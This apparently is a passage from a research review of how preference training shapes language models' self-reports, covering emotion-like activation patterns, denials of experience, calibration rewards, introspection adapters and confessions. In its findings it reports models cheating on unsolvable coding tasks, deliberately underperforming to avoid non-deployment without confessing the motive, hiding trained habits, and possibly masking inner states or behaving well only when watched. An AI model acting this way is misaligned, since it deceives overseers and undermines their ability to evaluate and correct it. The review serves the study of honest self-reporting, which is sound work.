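They also observed the effect when they trained student models to reproduce a teacher's predictions on an image dataset. With the usual KL objective, a student could match the predictions and still lose concepts that a simple probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts much better. For RLHF and RLAIF, this means a small KL divergence from the starting model does not by itself guarantee that the model's internal representations have stayed the same.

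However, these proofs show what is possible among all models of a certain form, and training produces only some of those models. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that large networks tend to reach similar solutions. Fine-tuning also starts from existing weights. Prasad and colleagues rely on this when they train a probe on the original Gemma and apply it to the fine-tuned version, where it works well enough to choose among the model's corrections. But both theorems concern only the last layer, so models can arrive at the same last layer through different computations.

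Training also changes what happens inside a model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that training after pretraining changed the activity of patterns linked to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find these patterns, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it read them. The patterns came from pretraining, but later training made those for "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and the one for "exasperated" less active. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels any of these emotions.

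The patterns also affect behaviour. In programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, the "desperate" pattern became more active after each failure and peaked as the model considered cheating. Weakening the "calm" pattern made the model cheat more and fill its text with capitalised outbursts. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a labeller reading only for tone would have had no reason for concern.

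If developers penalise the outbursts, training could make the model less desperate, or it could leave the desperation in place and keep it out of the text. Both changes earn the same reward. Training might favour the simpler change, but nobody has shown which one that is. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may teach it to mask what is going on inside.

### What labels teach a model to say about itself

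When a model describes itself, the labeller often has nothing to check the description against, as it would for the date a bridge opened. If a user asks whether the model has preferences of its own, one reply might be that it has none and another that it may have something like them. The labeller has to pick the reply that sounds right, based on a written principle or its own view of what AI systems are like.

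Preference training can remove most of the evidence that a model's report gives about its inner state. Suppose that, before this training, models with a certain state deny having it in 30% of their replies, and models without it do so in 70%. Models without the state are then 2.3 times as likely to deny having it. Now suppose the reward model scores denials one point higher and the KL weight β is 0.2. For both kinds of model, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a denial by exp(1/0.2), or 148. Models with the state now deny having it 98.5% of the time, and models without it do so 99.7% of the time.

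After this training, a model without the state is only 1.01 times as likely to deny having it as a model with the state, so a denial is almost no evidence either way. An admission would still be informative, at odds of about five to one, but models with the state would admit to it in only 15 of 1,000 replies. If the labels favoured admissions instead, admissions would become just as uninformative.

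*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often models deny having preferences or experiences, using 4,595 conversations with 115 models from more than 25 providers, about 40 per model. In each three-turn conversation, the model says what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, responds to that prompt, and then describes the quality of its thinking during the task and rates it on 16 scales. A language model labelled the denials, and people checked a sample of its labels.

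Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experience in the final turn of 18.0%. Models that denied preferences at the start later denied experience in 52% of conversations if they had chosen a prompt about consciousness, and in 63% if they had not. For models that didn't deny preferences, the rates were 10% and 16%. Prompts about consciousness may make later denials less likely, or the same training may discourage models from both choosing the topic and admitting to experience.

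Denial rates varied widely by provider. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied in 82% to 95% of conversations in both the opening and last turns, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 went from 5% in the opening turn to 85% in the last. DeTure takes this clustering as evidence that companies train denial on purpose. That is plausible, but the study had no access to training data. Meta has also used RLHF on Llama chat models, as Casper and colleagues note, so preference training alone does not produce denials. Whether it does presumably depends on which replies are labelled as better.

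DeTure goes further and argues that a model taught to misrepresent its own states cannot be trusted to report on anything else about itself. The benchmark cannot support so strong a claim because it has no ground truth about what any model experiences. It measures whether a model's statements are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. Naming a prompt when asked for one does not show that a model enjoys anything. DeTure proposes testing whether models that deny more also write less faithful reasoning, but has not run the test.

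Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, showed that changing the prompt can reverse such reports. They told seven models to focus on their own focusing and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. For comparison, they asked the same question after having the models write about Roman history, after having them generate ideas about consciousness, and with no earlier request. The table gives the share of 50 trials in which a language model judged that the reply reported an experience.

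| Model | No earlier request | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | Focus on focusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0–2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Claude 4 Opus freely reported having experiences except after the request that mentioned consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that the word triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training.

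Berg and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.3 70B for features linked to deception and role-play. With the self-referential prompt, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they weakened these features and in 16% when they strengthened them. If the claims of experience were an act, weakening the features should have made them less common. On a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, the model's accuracy was 44% with the features weakened and 20% with them strengthened. Berg and colleagues conclude that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

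There are other explanations, several of which the paper acknowledges. Weakening the features might undo some of the training to deny consciousness, although it did not make the model more willing to produce other kinds of discouraged content. The model might also be imitating how people write about meditation and awareness without representing this as an act, in which case features for role-play would not reveal it. The adjectives that different models chose for their state were also more alike after the self-referential prompt than after the history request, with an average similarity of 0.657 against 0.628. This result is weaker than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test treats 9,591 pairs as independent when they come from only about 139 replies.

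The model's denials and affirmations cannot both be right if they describe a lasting property of the model, but they could be if the prompt creates the state they report. A labeller cannot tell from the replies which is the case. Rewarding either kind of reply would change how often the model gives it without showing which explanation is correct.

### Is good behaviour enough?

Some researchers consider the gap between outputs and inner states decisive for safety. In the position paper *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF can penalise a model for saying that it knows it is in a test, but not for knowing it without saying so. The penalty may teach the model to conceal what it knows. They raise a similar worry about Constitutional AI, where a model that recognises the constitution as a product of training might follow it only because disobedience has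 consequences. While those consequences last, it would give the same answers as a model that accepts the principles. These are arguments about what could happen, and the paper does not show that current models reason this way.

Others put more weight on how a model behaves across many situations. Pres and colleagues think developers can describe much of what they want, including accurate self-descriptions, as relations among a model's outputs. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be useful without being faithful, as long as it gives some warning of misconduct. Even Santos-Grueiro, who proved that tests cannot identify what produces good behaviour, accepts that tests find real failures and limit how badly a model behaves under the tested conditions.

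Both sides could accept that a difference that never affects behaviour poses no danger to users. They disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate from the situations tested. For a model that suggests recipes, a broad sample of ordinary requests covers most of what can go wrong. Such a sample is much less reassuring for a model that controls important systems and can tell when a test has ended, because it leaves out the cases that matter.

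Behaviour is also better evidence for some claims than for others. If the unsure model keeps saying it is sure, people who check its answers will eventually find that it is wrong nearly half the time. No similar record of errors builds up when a model claims to have experiences or denies having them.

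## Training self-reports against what they describe

For many other self-reports, developers can deliberately compile a record of errors by measuring how often a model is right, what influences its decisions, or what happens when someone changes its activations. They can then reward reports that match these measurements, regardless of how plausible the reports sound to a labeller.

Suppose a model says it never gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer, but it gives in during 40 of 100 test conversations. Developers can train the model to stand firm, which makes its claim true, or train it to say it gives in about 40% of the time. Pres and colleagues call changing the behaviour *self-alignment* and changing the claim *self-description*, and they treat both as ways to make a model consistent with itself. They cite studies in which models described themselves as well behaved on questionnaires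 but did not reliably act that way in later tasks.

### Moving the behaviour or the description

RLAIF with self-judging is a form of self-alignment. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x and then gives the answer a score s. Training adjusts the policy π to make this quantity larger on average:

s · ln π(y | x)

The update treats the score as fixed and makes highly scored answers more probable, so the behaviour moves towards the model's evaluation of it. In self-description training, developers ask a question q about the model and obtain the correct description d by measurement. They then make this quantity larger:

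ln π(d | q)

This training changes the model's description to match its behaviour more closely, without changing the behaviour. In the example, q is the question of how often the model gives in to users, and d is "in about 40% of conversations".

Self-alignment helps only if the model's evaluation is sound. Otherwise, it can entrench a fault, as consistency training can. Self-description leaves the fault in place but lets developers learn about it. Because the same weights produce the behaviour and the description, training the description can also change the behaviour, so developers may have to measure the behaviour again.

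### Confidence

Confidence is the simplest thing to check. Let a be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the confidence that the model states. The *Brier score* is the squared error (c − a)², so lower is better. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model cannot reduce the first term by changing its stated confidence. The second term is zero only when c equals p. A rule like this, which gives the true probability the best expected score, is called a *proper scoring rule*.

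The unsure model in the bridge example is right 55% of the time. Its expected score is 0.41 if it reports a confidence of 0.95, and 0.25 if it reports 0.55. Lower scores are better, so the score favors honest reporting. The model can do better still if it can tell which answers are doubtful. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on half its questions and 15% of the time on the other half. Reporting 0.55 every time would score 0.25, but reporting 0.95 on the first half and 0.15 on the second would lower the score to 0.09.

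A model could also get a perfect Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a reward for correct answers:

reward = a − (c − a)²

An honest model that is right with probability p then has an expected reward of p². This is 0.30 for the unsure model and zero for one that is deliberately wrong. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the unsure model's expected reward for its honest best guess would be −0.14, less than the zero it would still get for a deliberate mistake.

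The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions accompanied by paragraphs of evidence, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the model trained on correctness alone, the table also shows two ways of estimating confidence that don't rely on the model's own report: a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the solution, and a linear probe on the last layer.

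| Method | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Same, confidence from a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
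| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy, and part of the gain carried over to other tasks. Rewarding only correctness made calibration on those tasks worse than before training. The calibrated model's small lead over the second model is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because only the calibrated model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty.

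This reward requires knowing which answers are correct. Suppose an AI labeller approves 90% of the unsure model's answers, although only 55% are right. If the labeller's verdicts replace a, stating 0.90 gives an expected score of 0.09, while the honest 0.55 gives 0.21, and lower is better. Training would therefore teach the model to predict the labeller's approval.

Even with an answer key, the reward depends only on the model's text and the correct answer, so two models with identical outputs earn identical rewards. A model that has learned that it often gets dates wrong can do well without using any inner state.

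### Reporting the reasons for a choice

People may want to know why a model chose something as well as how sure it is. For Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, the reasons were numerical weights that the researchers had picked at random. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five weights between −100 and 100 for features like ceiling height. Each character picks the option with the higher total:

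total = Σ (weight of the feature) × (value of the feature)

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices for the characters and estimated from these which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them to state the weights. A model could not infer from common sense, for example, that this Macbeth dislikes high ceilings.

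The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights, about 0.80.

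The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had implanted. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a product such as breakfast cereal. Correlations between stated and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. All of these tasks involve weighing features to choose between two options, so they don't test reports on other kinds of processing.

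In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked explanations by experiment. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" and trained a model to predict how the answer would change without the hint. They obtained the correct prediction by removing the hint and running Qwen3-8B again. In another task, while Qwen3-8B completed a sentence about Paris, they replaced some of its activations with activations from a sentence about Rome. The trained model had to predict whether the completion would change from "France" and, if so, to what.

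The table shows how often each model predicted the whole outcome correctly for Qwen3-8B.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| Replacing activations | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed about half the time. Models often fail to mention such hints in their chains of thought, and these results suggest that they can be trained to recognise the influence when asked about it.

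Fine-tuning changes Qwen3-8B's weights, so the trained model explains a frozen copy of the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they argue that explaining the original model is more useful than requiring the explanation to fit the trained one too.

### Reporting learned habits

Developers would also like a model to reveal habits that they did not know it had. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one small set of added weights, called an adapter, to bring out such reports in many versions of the same model. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and worked in three steps:

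1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, recommending the cheapest house or playing down fire risks.
2. They attached the same adapter to these copies and trained it to make each one describe its own habit. The copies' other weights stayed fixed.
3. They used direct preference optimisation to make accurate reports more probable than invented ones.

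The last step used AI labels, but the labelling model was given the correct answer. The adapter wrote reports for copies that the researchers had kept out of the second step, and the labelling model rated each report from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the known habit. Some training pairs combined a preferred report that scored at least 7 with a rejected one that scored at least two points lower. Other pairs set the true description against descriptions of unrelated habits. This step substantially improved reports on both familiar and new kinds of habit. The researchers suspect that it makes the adapter less likely to invent habits, much as preference training taught OLMo to deny an injection when there was none.

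The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden habits, such as subtly promoting one country's interests. Its developers had also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. But this score does not penalise wrong guesses, so it is a poor measure of false accusations.

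The adapter also worked on models that differed more from its training examples. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. A summarising system used the adapter's reports to list five possible habits per model, and the list included the hidden one 57.8% of the time. Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of reward models. Its self-reports included 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never their shared goal of getting high reward.

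False alarms are the main weakness. A model with none of the habits in the adapter's training data tends to report some of them anyway, especially the original Llama. Two models that had learned to underperform on purpose mentioned such behavior in 33.0% of their reports, but comparable models that had not learned it also did so in 15.8% of theirs. Adding a large set of harmless habits to the training examples reduced correct reports of some harmful AuditBench habits from 40.5% to 25.6%, which suggests that the reports depend partly on which habits the adapter has learned to treat as likely.

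Shenoy and colleagues found that larger models gave better reports. For habits of familiar kinds, accuracy rose from 37.7% with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size. Even a single vector added at one layer more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter model's rate of correct reports. They conclude that the model already has much of the information and that the adapter mainly helps the model express it.

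### Reporting a change in the activations

The most direct approach is to change a model's activations and train it to report the change. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) did this with small Llama models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They showed a model ten sentences, injected a concept vector while it processed one of them, and trained it to give that sentence's number.

They avoided yes-or-no questions because injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say yes to anything. The injections pushed it towards "yes" almost exactly as much when it was asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese as when it was asked whether it had detected a thought. They had the model choose among ten sentences instead, because a general tendency to say yes cannot help with that task.

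The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on concepts kept out of training rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The larger models gained less. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 16.8% to 28.3%. These figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths, and all three trained models reached 100% at their best settings. Training with random vectors instead of concept vectors raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 14.9%.

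Hahami and colleagues also asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a question the models had not been trained on. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, where random guessing would score 50%. They present this as evidence of a general ability, but on average the model only stopped doing worse than chance. In its best setting, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence that something it learned in training carried over to the new question, at least for some layers and strengths.

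Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task without revealing a general capacity. They cite a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained to detect injections and then detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. This shows that a model can learn the task, but the same model might be unable to report anything that arises in ordinary use. Hahami and colleagues did not test whether their models could detect naturally occurring states, such as a conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt.

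### Confessions

All these methods need a measured answer to check the self-report against. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without one. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives a further instruction to write a *confession*, which lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward.

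In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the true counts differ, and then reports in its confession that it missed the targets. A judge that counts badly may accept the labels at first, but it has much less to check when the confession identifies a specific sentence.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honest confessions might earn more reward than lies even when the model can sometimes fool the judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But if the model can convince the judge 90% of the time by showing exactly how it cheated,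 confessing earns more than lying.

OpenAI tested this on the word-count tasks, using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. As training went on, the model got better at deceiving the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Based on OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those without misconduct. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misconduct. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

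The judge can check a word count or a cheating program because the evidence is in the text, but it has much less evidence for checking a motive given in a confession. In one test, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers deliberately. In many of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted the wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay below the threshold. If a judge finds a false motive as convincing as the true one, the reward does not favor the true one.

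Barak and colleagues suggest that a confession might draw on more than the visible text, since the confessing model can still access the activations from its original answer. They propose testing whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. Until someone runs that test, we can't rule out that confessions are only good reviews of the transcript.

### A reward that contains an inner state

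Another design puts an estimate of an inner state into the reward itself and involves no language. In Petrowski and Gašić (2026), *Exploration Through Introspection*, a simulated agent looks for food on a grid of 7 × 7 squares. Its reward is

well-being = happiness − w · P(pain | everything observed so far)

Happiness depends on finding food and, in some versions, on the agent's expectations. Whenever happiness falls below zero, the agent records a "noxious" observation. A statistical model with fixed settings turns these observations into a probability of pain. The weight given to that probability is set by w.

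Agents with this term usually found more food. In one test, trials lasted 5,000 steps, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps, and happiness depended only on food. The best ordinary agent spent an average of 1,587 steps at the food, compared with 3,102 for the best agent with "normal" pain and 4,143 for the best with "chronic" pain.

The chronic-pain result shows why a better score does not prove self-awareness. In that version, noxious observations are equally likely with and without pain, so they provide no information about whether the agent is in pain. The probability of pain stays at about 0.78 whatever happens, and the agent receives a constant penalty at every step, which encourages it to keep searching. Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic model approximates a constant deduction. The design also has no independent measure of pain to check the agent's belief against.

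### Learning about oneself from the outside

A model might report on itself accurately by making inferences that any observer could make. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on Macbeth's choices could also have taught it to make suitable statements about Macbeth, without introspection. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the model was introspecting or relying on such training. Another model with the same training might guess the weights behind Jean Valjean's cereal choices just as well.

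Li and colleagues compared different models, and Qwen3-8B clearly predicted itself better than Llama did. In a third task, they trained several models to describe what kind of text each of a set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations responds to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative with similar activations, scored 77.0. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which a near-copy can share.

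Introspection Adapters provides some evidence against the outsider explanation. The adapter and the questions stay the same while the model underneath changes, so differences between the reports must come from what each model has learned. The reports therefore depend causally on what they describe, as required. But a model might still infer its habits from its own output. For example, one that keeps mentioning tidal pools might read its own first sentence and infer the habit. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim introspection in the strict sense.

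In an audit, how a model produces its self-reports matters most when nobody can check them, because their accuracy then depends entirely on how well the training generalises. A model that draws on its own internal state is more likely to report a new habit than one that has memorised facts about its old habits.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Training can make self-reports only as relevant as the measurements they are trained to match, so a developer could get accurate reports on everything measured and still miss what matters. Estimated weights summarise a model's choices without showing how the network computes them. An injected vector is an artificial disturbance. The reports that disclosed 16 habits left out the goal behind them.

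Errors in the measurements can also enter the reports. Li and colleagues trained their models on descriptions from an automated procedure that makes mistakes. The trained Llama scored slightly higher than these descriptions, 45.1 against 43.3, on a separate test of how well a description predicts a direction's activity. Training can therefore average out some random errors, but it would presumably reproduce a mistake the procedure makes consistently.

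Pres and colleagues hope that training on many kinds of consistency will generalise to kinds that nobody measured, just as training on varied instructions taught models to follow new ones. The adapter results give this limited support. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on seven categories of habits instead of one raised the rate of correct reports on familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

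Pres and colleagues point out that strong pressure for consistency, if it succeeds, may lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including how people train and test it. Such a model could behave well only when observed. They respond that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might simply report an intention to deceive, and that deception is harder to keep up across many related checks. Neither argument rules out deception, and they recommend continuing to test for it.

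### Reading the activations instead

Developers can already read every activation, so they may not need to ask the model anything. A copy of the model fine-tuned to interpret activations starts with the same internal features as the original, so in principle it could learn to report whatever the original can. Using the copy also avoids relying on answers from the original, which may have learned to deny or misdescribe its internal states.

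Neither approach always works better. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier located injections better than the model did. On AuditBench, the adapter beat tools that read activations, including models trained to interpret them. Damani and colleagues' calibrated model was more reliable than a linear probe, particularly on new tasks. These comparisons test particular tools, so a better probe could reverse the last two results.

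Self-reports also have practical advantages. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on one measure of describing its own features, while Qwen3-8B, learning to describe Llama's features, reached 35%. Users can also ask questions in ordinary language, without access to the weights. Li and colleagues still insist that developers check self-reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

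The line between the two approaches is not always clear. When Li and colleagues ask a model to describe one of its features, they insert the feature into the model's input in place of a word. The model then interprets something researchers have extracted, much as a separate interpreting model would. An introspection adapter is also a part that developers train and attach to the model.

A developer who trains a model to report a state has already measured that state in the training cases, so the report becomes useful when it is accurate about something the developer has not measured. AuditBench is a fair test of this because the adapter was not trained on any of those 56 models. The false alarms on the original Llama show that such reports are still far from replacing the measurement.
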